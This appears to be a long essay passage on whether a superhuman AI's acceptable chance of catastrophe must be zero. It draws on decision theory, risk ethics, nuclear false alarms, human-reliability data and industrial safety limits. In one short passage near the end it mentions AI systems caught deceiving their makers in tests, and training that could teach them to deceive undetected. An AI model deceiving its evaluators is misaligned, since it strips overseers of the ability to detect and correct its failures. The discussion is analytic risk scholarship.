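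Each trade looked good, but together they led to disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, which means it favors giving up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough gain. It may be timid, which means it allows people to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Otherwise, it must violate the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

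They also describe a version with losses, in which a reckless person accepts great suffering for certain to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently greater suffering. On this view, for each tiny probability, some finite loss is large enough to make the risk unacceptable. The zero limit is more extreme because, under it, one loss, extinction, is large enough at every nonzero probability. Only an infinite or absolutely overriding loss could meet that condition.

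Some philosophers accept the strange results. Hayden Wilkinson has defended a view very close to recklessness, which he calls "fanaticism". Moral uncertainty can also lead to a limit of zero. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who weighs rival moral theories by expected value, and gives any credence to a reckless theory, has to act recklessly. Similarly, someone who thought there was a 1 percent chance that extinction is infinitely bad might have to act as if it certainly were. But Beckstead and Thomas present this as a problem for that way of handling moral uncertainty, and they mention approaches that avoid it.

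The weakest premise is that refusing to use AI carries no chance of extinction. An asteroid, a nuclear war or an engineered plague could also end humanity, and a superhuman AI might prevent one of them. If refusing raised the total chance of extinction by even one in a trillion, giving absolute priority to preventing extinction would require people to build the AI. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, make a related point about a stranger who demands a wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. They suggest considering many possible muggers, since an equally unlikely and equally large reward might depend on keeping the wallet. Extinction is likewise possible whether people build the AI or refuse, so absolute priority would require choosing the option with the lower total risk, which could be either.

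### Consent to risk

Someone who distrusts all this arithmetic may still object that AI companies are gambling with other people's lives. As an argument for zero, the objection becomes:

1. Everyone has a right that others not kill them.
2. This right also forbids exposing them to any chance of death, however small.
3. Only the exposed person can waive it, by consenting.
4. A superhuman AI with any chance of causing mass death exposes everyone, and many people have not consented.
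5. So nobody may use it.

Unlike the argument from the badness of extinction, this one gives a reason to treat building an AI differently from refusing to build it. A company that refuses may leave people exposed to plagues, but it doesn't cause their exposure.

A limit of zero also accounts for fairness and individual rights, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbors a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, while sending the repairman would kill fewer than one. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe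 his rights.

If the right is absolute and covers every chance of death, it forbids driving through a town, because that slightly raises the pedestrians' risk of dying. It also forbids flying an airliner, which may crash into the houses of people who never bought a ticket. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Requiring consent doesn't solve it. Hansson points out that each resident could veto every car and each driver could veto the neighbors' coal heating, resulting in "a society of stalemates". Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions doesn't solve it either, because they might reasonably use different rules for deciding under risk.

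The simplest repair is to let the right lapse below some probability. Hansson quotes Robert Nozick's 1974 objection that a tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no principled way to set that threshold. Another repair allows people to impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. This works for a dented car, but nobody can compensate the dead, and after extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, would judge whether imposing a risk is permissible without relying on the size of the risk each individual imposes.

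Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk and asks when other considerations override it. He first considers requiring that each exposed person gain more than she risks, but this would stop nearly all traffic, since most drivers do nothing for the people they put at risk. So he allows people to exchange risks. For example, a person might accept the risk from other people's driving in return for being allowed to drive herself, or live near a factory that supplies others while they live near one that supplies her. But such a system could still leave a lower class with most of the risk and hardly any of the gain. His final rule therefore allows people to expose someone to a risk only within a system of shared risks that leaves her better off and gives her a fair share of the gains.

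Hansson's rule would permit a rate above zero, but only if the developers of a superhuman AI could show each exposed person why the arrangement was fair to her. A project whose owners kept most of the gains while everyone shared the danger would probably fail this test, even if its total benefits far outweighed its risks.

A defender of zero could instead try to distinguish AI from driving by the kind of harm involved. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm (2018) looks for a principle that would prevent large-scale catastrophes without halting desirable progress, and considers whether people could repair the harm. Society can recover from a car crash, even though the victims can't, but nobody could repair extinction. A zero limit on irreparable harm of that size would allow ordinary traffic but forbid superhuman AI. It would presumably also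 forbid nuclear arsenals and the most dangerous virus research, which many people already want to ban.

This is probably the most defensible form of the zero limit, but the phrase "any chance" is still a problem. In 1914 a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo brought Archduke Franz Ferdinand within range of his assassin, and a world war followed. If every car trip has a minute chance of starting a war that ends humanity, even this narrower limit forbids driving, unless its defenders can set aside far-fetched possibilities.

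### Precaution

The precautionary principle comes in many versions. Roughly, it calls for action against serious threats even before anyone has proved them. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" version, which draws on John Rawls's work on justice. It recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under certain conditions:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
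- They care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Estimates of doom from 10 to 99.99 percent suggest that people lack reliable probabilities for superhuman AI. Hansson gives another reason not to rely on averages. If a region expects 400 traffic deaths a year with optional seat belts and 300 with compulsory ones, the belt law will save about 100 people a year, because luck mostly evens out over many accidents. Luck can't even out this way for a nuclear war, no matter how many other decisions people make.

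But if the case for precaution depends on missing probabilities, it weakens once someone supplies them, so it would support refusing on present knowledge but not a permanent limit of zero. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this basis for precaution from another, on which people should pay more attention to the worse scenarios. That would lower the acceptable rate, but to bring it to zero people would have to ignore everything except the worst case, and few could live like that. Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to Beckstead and Thomas's paper, gives the example of someone who runs out of toilet paper because they won't risk being killed by a car on the way to the shops.

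It is doubtful that people meet the condition of caring little about the extra gains. Parents of a child with an incurable disease might care a great deal about an AI that could find a cure. The condition is easier to meet if Yampolskiy and Spellchecker are right that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits.

Gardiner's rule also needs one option with an acceptable worst case. If building AI could end humanity, and not building it could leave humanity to die in a plague that AI would have stopped, both options have the same worst case and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. A defender may reply that the plague is much less likely. That may well be true, but the rule is meant for cases where people can't judge how likely the outcomes are.

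The requirement that threats be realistic also counts against a limit of exactly zero. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that everyone working on the principle seems to agree that far-fetched threats do not justify precaution. The line is hard to draw, but a well-established one-in-a-trillion chance would presumably count as far-fetched. If so, Gardiner's rule would permit an AI with that rate of catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* questions whether any single decision rule captures precaution, and proposes a few practices from navigation as a better guide to people's intuitions about it.

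### Risks small enough to ignore

If people may set aside some risks as far-fetched, perhaps they may ignore every risk below a certain size. Regulators call such risks *de minimis*. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for deadly risks put the cutoff at one in 100,000 or one in a million.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how people should decide should not include a probability cutoff below which risks are ignored. Their main objection is that ignored risks add up. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that it kills anyone is about one in 1,000, which the council ignores because it falls below the cutoff. If 10,000 such towns do the same, about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 20,000.

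To account for how small risks add up, regulators would have to judge a chemical's risk to the whole population over time, along with the risks from other chemicals people will be exposed to. No regulator can foresee all of that, and a cutoff that requires such an analysis no longer saves any work. The same problem would arise with AI. If 1,000 developers each ignored an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, their combined risk would be about one in 1,000.

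Lundgren and Stefánsson also describe two playground paints that are identical except that one has a minute chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. An official who ignores that chance has no reason to choose the harmless paint, even though it costs no more.

The cutoff still has defenders. Aven and Seif called it useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* would let people ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes, whatever their probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson also reject this proposal. Smith's proposal would be hard to apply to superhuman AI because nobody knows how such a system normally behaves.

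Rejecting the cutoff doesn't commit anyone to a limit of zero. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may consider a medicine's likely side effects and still accept them because the benefit is worth it. Similarly, a government could take every chance of catastrophe into account, however small, and still accept some.

### Zero as an aim and zero as a condition

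Zero is appealing largely because it is a sensible aim. People who aim at zero prefer lower rates and keep looking for improvements, as the playground example suggests they should. In 1997 Sweden adopted the aim of eliminating road deaths, but it kept its roads open. British safety regulators likewise ask companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" but do not require companies to eliminate them.

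If a system may be used only once its risk is zero, then on Yampolskiy's view it may never be used. Legislators have sometimes written conditions like this. In *De Minimis Risk*, Fiksel observes that American laws on environmental and technological risk often contain absolute statements that nobody can realistically satisfy, and that regulators have struggled to work out what Congress meant.

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies for the next 50 years. Under one, a closely supervised superhuman AI helps prevent wars and pandemics, and the chance of human extinction from all causes is 0.1 percent. Under the other, nobody builds such an AI, and the chance is 0.3 percent. If the zero limit applies to the total chance, it rules out both policies, even though the government must choose one. With eight billion people alive, the expected losses are 8 million lives with the AI and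 24 million without it, but the limit gives no basis for choosing between them.

A defender could apply the limit only to risks from AI. The answer would then be not to build, even though that policy is three times as likely to end in extinction. Someone who objects to imposing risks on people without their consent might accept that, but someone whose only reason for the limit is the badness of extinction could not.

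Even if the zero limit applies only to AI, it can't rank two AI systems that both carry some risk. If a company will run one of two systems regardless, and their chances of causing extinction are 0.1 and 0.3 percent, the limit forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the safer one. An engineer who reduced a system's risk from 0.3 to 0.1 percent would save 16 million lives in expectation, but the system would be as unacceptable under the limit as it was before.

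## How often people entrusted with catastrophic power have erred

If people had to pose zero risk of causing a catastrophe, nobody would be fit to command a nuclear submarine. Governments have nevertheless given thousands of people some part in launching nuclear weapons. Rowan writes in *A Perfect Record* that in the first 70 years of the nuclear age, no warhead detonated by accident and nobody launched one without authorization. People did make serious mistakes in that time, but officials kept many of them secret for years, and historians still disagree about how close some came to causing a war.

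### Four close calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had four diesel submarines near Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On the night of October 27 one of them, B-59, had to surface among American warships to recharge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has reconstructed what probably happened next. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the submarine with searchlights on and fired their cannons past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him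 down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

The evidence for this is thin. The man who described the scene in 2012 had commanded a different submarine, and none of the B-59 crew members who confirmed the order saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did see it, but he never mentioned an order to use the nuclear torpedo in his only known public talk about that night. The B-59 officer Vadim Orlov gave a different account, printed in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. He said Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still under water, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. A popular version, told in The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), adds that the political officer had agreed to fire, that two approvals would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov was aboard only by coincidence. If that version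 is right, the same outburst on one of the other three submarines might have ended with a nuclear explosion at sea. Whether that would have led to a full-scale war is also uncertain.

The second case began at about three in the morning on November 9, 1979, when displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the false alarm to software that NORAD was using to simulate an attack and test its computers. The software had somehow moved into the live warning display, and NORAD could never reproduce the fault. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Colonel William Odom phoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. According to Robert Gates,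 who later ran the CIA, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, people at two other command posts had noticed that something was wrong, because NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles while working radars detected none. An emergency conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD itself took eight minutes to become confident of this. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

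Brown concluded that the safeguards had worked. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if the same fault had occurred during a political crisis or a real Soviet missile test, nervous officers might have launched bombers or done something worse.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Tensions were high, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The computer reported one incoming American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. According to a reconstruction by Chatham House, the British policy institute, based mostly on interviews with Petrov, further satellite readings matched the warning and bad weather prevented a visual check. Petrov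 later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He reported a false alarm because radar had not confirmed the attack, he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer. Sunlight reflected onto the satellite's sensors had caused the warning.

Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night, and Chatham House suggests that another officer might have trusted the computer. Pavel Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) calls his conduct commendable but doubts that it prevented a war. At least three more levels of command stood above his, and some would certainly have recognized the alarm as false. Even if they hadn't, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, which readies the launch system. On this account, no missiles would have flown until the system detected nuclear explosions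 on Soviet territory. It is also unclear whether Petrov could have kept the warning from his superiors, since the satellite system may have sent it to them automatically.

In the last case, historians disagree about whether the alarm reached the president. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. They had notified Russia, but the notice didn't reach the radar operators, and the rocket looked to them like an American missile fired from a submarine. Within minutes the Russians worked out that it was no threat. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which links the president to the military commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares the conflicting accounts. A former CIA officer called it the most dangerous moment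 of the nuclear missile age. Podvig thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterward. Russia was doing badly in its war in Chechnya and wanted to look strong, and the military branch that ran the warning radars was trying to avoid a takeover by another branch. Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

Historians draw opposite lessons from cases like these. An earlier Chatham House report credits luck and people who disobeyed protocol. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful and that none of the incidents came very close to catastrophe. Either side can cite Petrov, because he departed from procedure but also had several levels of command above him.

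### Estimates of the chance of accidental nuclear war

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work in cryptography, searched for a study that estimated how often nuclear deterrence would fail, and found none. He therefore made his own estimate by breaking one route to war into steps. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, describes the route, which is a repeat of the Cuban crisis:

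1. Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba. Hellman counted three such events in 50 years, or 6 percent a year.
2. It produces a major crisis, with a probability of about 33 percent.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon in that crisis, with a probability of 10 to 50 percent.
4. The first use grows into a full-scale war.

Multiplying the first three steps gives a chance of between 0.2 and 1 percent a year that a nuclear weapon is used. The fourth step makes full-scale war by this route less likely than that. But Hellman left out every other route, so he treated the result as a lower bound and put the total chance of deterrence failing at around 1 percent a year. At that rate, a child born today would have about a 57 percent chance of experiencing a nuclear war within 85 years. Hellman's estimate is a million times the rate he considers acceptable, one in 100 million a year, which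 is also the rate Russell proposes for AI.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated only the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a failure. They multiplied the yearly rate of each kind of false alarm by the chance that it reaches the country's leaders and the chance that the leaders then launch, and added the results. The alarm rates came from American records for 1977 to 1983. Because most of the other inputs were uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

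The median result was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would believe a warning only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

The least certain input is probably the chance that leaders would launch. No leader has ever done so on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the occasions when leaders held back. They knew of only one occasion when a leader explicitly considered launching, the Norwegian rocket incident, which gives an average launch probability of one in three. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no cases, and the average rises to one in two. Removing a supposed near-miss from the record therefore raises this part of the estimate. The three researchers acknowledge that their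 method is weakest here, and they advise readers to rely more on ranges than on single values.

Hellman's 1 percent is close to the median that Barrett and colleagues found, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because his figure covers every cause of nuclear war, theirs covers only false alarms, and they took their estimate of the chance of a crisis from him. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* reports that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war range from zero to certainty and rest largely on intuition.

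### Why a clean record proves little

Decades without an accidental nuclear war do not show that the yearly chance is tiny. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, by the usual statistical standard, the 37 years without one from 1975 to 2012 rule out only rates above about 8 percent a year. If the chance of war is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through 37 of them is (1 − p)^37, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.08.

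Lower rates are even harder to tell apart. At 1 percent a year, the chance of 37 clean years is 69 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 96 percent. Someone who first thought these two rates equally likely would, after seeing the record, favor the lower one by only 1.4 to 1. Excluding a rate of 1 percent by the same standard would take about 300 clean years, and excluding 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, lowers the limit from 8 percent to about 4.6 percent, but this treats the year of the Cuban crisis as no more dangerous than the calmest year of the 1990s.

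Survivorship bias is another problem. If an all-out war would have killed most of the people who might later examine the record, those who do examine it are likely to find no such war, even if the rate of such wars was high.

Near-misses can help researchers estimate the rate of nuclear war only if they know how often a near-miss turns into a war. Petrov's alarm might have had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a launch, or one in a million if Podvig is right about the Soviet system. The two sides in the dispute over close calls can therefore agree on the list of incidents and still estimate very different rates of war.

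### How often individuals fail

Figures on people's mistakes are much better than figures on wars, because people make mistakes often enough to be counted. The figures on mistakes measure different kinds of failure in different units, so they can't be put on a single scale.

The American military certifies people who handle nuclear weapons under its Personnel Reliability Program and withdraws certification from those found to have problems such as drug abuse, heavy drinking or mental illness. In the late 1970s the program covered nearly 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 of them a year, or about 4 percent. This rate doesn't measure how often people made errors with weapons. Some of those removed might never have made a serious mistake, and others with the same problems may have served for years before anyone noticed.

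Screening can also miss problems that colleagues share. In 2014 the Air Force suspended 34 missile launch officers accused of cheating on tests of their weapons knowledge. It discovered the cheating only because it was investigating drug use, according to Common Dreams (2014).

The closest equivalent to an unauthorized launch for an airline pilot is crashing on purpose. Since 1980 pilots have done this in at least four airliners with passengers aboard, and in perhaps four more where investigators disagreed or reached no firm conclusion. Airlines made roughly a billion flights in that time, so the rate is between one in 250 million and one in 125 million per flight. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. The captain could have stopped him but could not get back in, because airlines had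 strengthened cockpit doors to keep out attackers after the hijackings of September 2001.

Ordinary mistakes are far more common. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants estimate them with human reliability analysis, which assigns each task a chance of error. The standard source, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), puts the chance of many routine slips, such as misreading a dial or skipping a step in a written procedure, between about one in 1,000 and one in 100 per task. An operator who performs 100 tasks a day at the lower rate would make a mistake about every ten days. Many of the handbook's numbers come from expert judgment rather than counted errors, and stress makes errors more likely.

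Swain and Guttmann also estimated how long a power plant's control-room crew needs to diagnose an emergency. In their basic model, the crew has about a 1 in 10 chance of still not knowing what is wrong after ten minutes, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance after thirty. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The comparison suggests how much a few extra minutes might help, though a missile warning center differs from a power plant.

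### From one person's error to a catastrophe

None of these is a catastrophe rate for a whole system. The missile officer at the start of this reference might mistake one alarm in 100 for a real attack, but whether anyone then launches missiles depends on the other people, the command chain and the time available. On the submarine B-59, Savitsky made the error, but the crew did not fire the torpedo.

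American records show that the system filters out most alarms early. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, counts 147 conferences that officers held from January 1979 through June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four incidents went on to the next level, which brings in more senior people. One was a real Soviet training launch, and another began when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. Odom received a call about that one too, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No alarm reached the final level, the conference that includes the president.

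Other safeguards reduce risk without requiring anyone to have better judgment. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median chance of war would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes research on aircraft carriers, power grids and nuclear plants that avoid accidents. One practice they share is letting anyone, however junior, raise an alarm and halt operations.

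The most familiar safeguard is to require two people to agree. Suppose a false alarm leads to a launch only if two officers both believe it, and each believes one false alarm in 100. If their errors are independent, both will believe one false alarm in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), so a false alarm is 100 times less likely to cause a launch than it would be with one officer.

Now suppose both officers watch the same display. In 99 false alarms out of 100, something on it looks odd, and each officer is fooled only about once in 1,000. In the other one, it looks exactly like a real attack, and each officer is fooled nine times in ten. Each officer still believes about one false alarm in 100 overall, so their individual records look the same as before. But both are now wrong in about 0.81 percent of false alarms (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9), or one in 123, so adding the second officer barely helps. A third watching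 the same display would improve the rate only to about one in 137, instead of the one in a million expected if the three erred independently.

Swain and Guttmann allowed for this by defining five levels of dependence between two people's errors. Applied to officers who each err once in 100, their formulas give:

| Dependence | Chance the second officer errs if the first has | Chance that both err |
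|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | about 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The chance that the officers err together varies a hundredfold across the rows, even though each officer is equally reliable in every row. Testing the officers one at a time would not show which row applies to them.

On September 1, 1983, a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace near the track of an American spy plane, and Soviet radar operators mistook it for the spy plane. The fighter pilot who followed it reported that it had flashing lights, but this worried nobody on the ground, and he was ordered to fire. He shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people aboard. Several people could have prevented the shooting, but they relied on the same mistaken identification.

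In June 1980, American officers were able to check a false warning of attack against a separate source. A faulty circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts began replacing zeros with twos, so screens there showed missiles that did not exist. Bomber crews started their engines. The officers soon noticed that the warning satellites and radars had detected nothing and that different command posts were receiving different numbers. Until then, the duty officer at the bomber command had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, he was to compare NORAD's message with data coming directly from the sensors. This made a single faulty circuit less likely to mislead the officers, even if they were no more careful than before.

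These checks are weakest at the top of the command chain. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The officers who receive the order confirm that it is genuine and could refuse it if they thought it unlawful, but they aren't required to judge whether the president has made a mistake.

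## What the toleration of risk by institutions does and does not justify

Presidents, missile officers and pilots all have some chance of causing a disaster, and the institutions that rely on them know it. This suggests an argument for allowing a superhuman AI some chance as well:

1. Institutions knowingly accept nonzero rates of disaster.
2. They are right to accept them.
3. A superhuman AI with a low enough catastrophe rate would not differ from these cases in any way that matters.
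4. So a nonzero catastrophe rate is acceptable for a superhuman AI.

The first premise is true of plane crashes and reactor accidents, but it is less clear that any institution has knowingly accepted a chance of human extinction. The third premise depends on what makes those ordinary risks acceptable.

### Three official limits

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of safety limits from many industries, includes these three from American regulators:

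- The worst aircraft failures should have a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour, the aviation limit mentioned earlier.
- Damage to a nuclear reactor's core should have a probability below one in 10,000 per reactor-year.
- A rocket launch should cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, and should expose no member of the public to more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming one.

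None of these limits is zero. If 400 reactors all ran at exactly the limit for core damage, one core would be damaged every 25 years on average. The overall launch limit is on the expected number of people hurt, so a one-in-a-million chance of hurting 100 people counts the same as a one-in-10,000 chance of hurting one.

Setting a risk limit doesn't guarantee that anyone meets it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, reports that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. The actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100.

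### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British nuclear regulators rely less on fixed numbers. They ask operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule that Behrens and Özcan outline in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The operator submits a safety case, a written argument that sets out the plant's hazards, how the operator has reduced each one, and why reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator judges each plant individually, so two plants may have different levels of risk.

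Suppose the regulator values preventing one expected death at £2 million, and a backup pump would prevent one expected death over the plant's life. If the pump costs £1 million, the operator has to buy it. The operator would probably have to buy it at £4 million too, because it can refuse only if the cost grossly exceeds the benefit. At £200 million it could refuse.

If an AI might kill all eight billion people, cutting the chance by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, which at £2 million each is worth £16 billion. The same rule would therefore require a developer to spend £16 billion if it knew of a way to reduce the risk by that much for that amount.

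But a very dangerous AI could still pass this test. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and nobody knew a practicable way to make it safer, its risk would already be as low as reasonably practicable, unless the regulator counted leaving it switched off as a practicable measure. British nuclear regulation avoids this problem by also setting an upper limit, the one in 10,000 per plant-year mentioned earlier, above which a risk is unacceptable. A rule for AI would need an upper limit too, and someone would have to justify it separately.

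### Why people can live with these risks

All three official limits apply to accidents with a bounded loss. A plane crash may kill several hundred people and a reactor accident may ruin a region, but the rest of the world survives. Companies become much stricter as the possible loss grows. According to the engineer writing for MIRI, the highest risk that well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. They would not accept the same chance of poisoning a nearby city. For dangers of that size, they add several layers of protection and don't start an operation unless they can guarantee its safety with enough confidence.

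Industries also avoid relying on low probability alone for the worst events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors and finds that all of them combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees, which are requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. For example, a designer might have to show that no single broken part can bring down an aircraft.

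The loss a superhuman AI could cause would be bounded only if people could show that it had no way of causing a catastrophe. Its catastrophe rate would then be zero, so there would be no catastrophic risk to tolerate.

People also tolerate these risks because they learn from accidents. Behrens and Özcan point out that some industries got safety rules surprisingly late, often only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dams failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. If Yudkowsky's one-try argument is right, nobody would be left to write the rules after an AI catastrophe, though people could still learn from smaller accidents.

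How much people learn from small accidents depends on whether they notice them. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tire right away but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. Tests sometimes catch an AI deceiving its makers, which is an evident failure. If the makers then train the AI to pass those tests, they may teach it to deceive them without getting caught, which would make the failure hidden.

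Independent regulators are another reason for public trust. In the nuclear industry, a government agency decides how much risk is acceptable, the operator has to prove that its plant complies, and inspectors check. Behrens and Özcan compared this with AI and found that developers mostly governed themselves and that government oversight relied largely on voluntary commitments. Governments have since gained more power over AI companies, notably in the EU. Of all the conditions, this may be the easiest to meet, because legislators can create a regulator without any scientific breakthrough, although the regulator would still need a way to find out how dangerous an AI was.

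Nuclear regulators can estimate the risk of an accident because engineers have decades of records and can trace how a stuck valve leads to an overheated core. As Touzet and colleagues explain, developers "grow" current AI models from data and computing power instead of assembling them from designed parts, so they have no blueprint for predicting how a model will behave. This is a good reason to refuse the risk from superhuman AI on present knowledge. That reason would weaken if researchers learned to build AI with provable safety properties, which Touzet and colleagues consider an urgent need.

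Finally, the people exposed to these risks usually get something in return. Passengers reach their destination, and a reactor's neighbors use its electricity. Astronauts know the danger and choose to fly. People who live near a launch site may gain little from the launch, and the limit on their risk is about 3,700 times stricter than NASA's limit for its crews. A superhuman AI would endanger everyone, including people who never asked for it, so the bystander's limit is the fairer comparison. Many of those people might benefit greatly, for instance from new medicines, but whether each would get a fair share, as Hansson's rule requires, depends on who owns the AI and what they do with it.

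The important differences between a superhuman AI and an airliner or a reactor don't show that the AI's acceptable catastrophe rate is zero. The one-in-a-billion aircraft limit applies to accidents that kill hundreds of people, and someone could propose a much lower, nonzero limit for an accident that kills billions. Past cases in which people thought an experiment might destroy the world are a helpful comparison.

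### Trinity and the "three in a million"

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments.

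Hans Bethe, the project's leading theorist, soon calculated that such a fire was extremely unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the argument in detail. Fusion would heat the air, but fast electrons in the hot air would give off X-rays, which would carry energy away. The fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Where the three men were unsure of a quantity, they assumed a value that made the fire more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse about as often as their size allowed. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

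When the first atomic bomb, Trinity, exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so ignition of the atmosphere "could not be deemed impossible", Wiescher and Langanke write. Teller and his colleagues wrote their report the following year. The United States went on to test much larger bombs, which reduced the estimated margin of safety. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates with an accelerator built for the purpose and found them lower than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements were needed.

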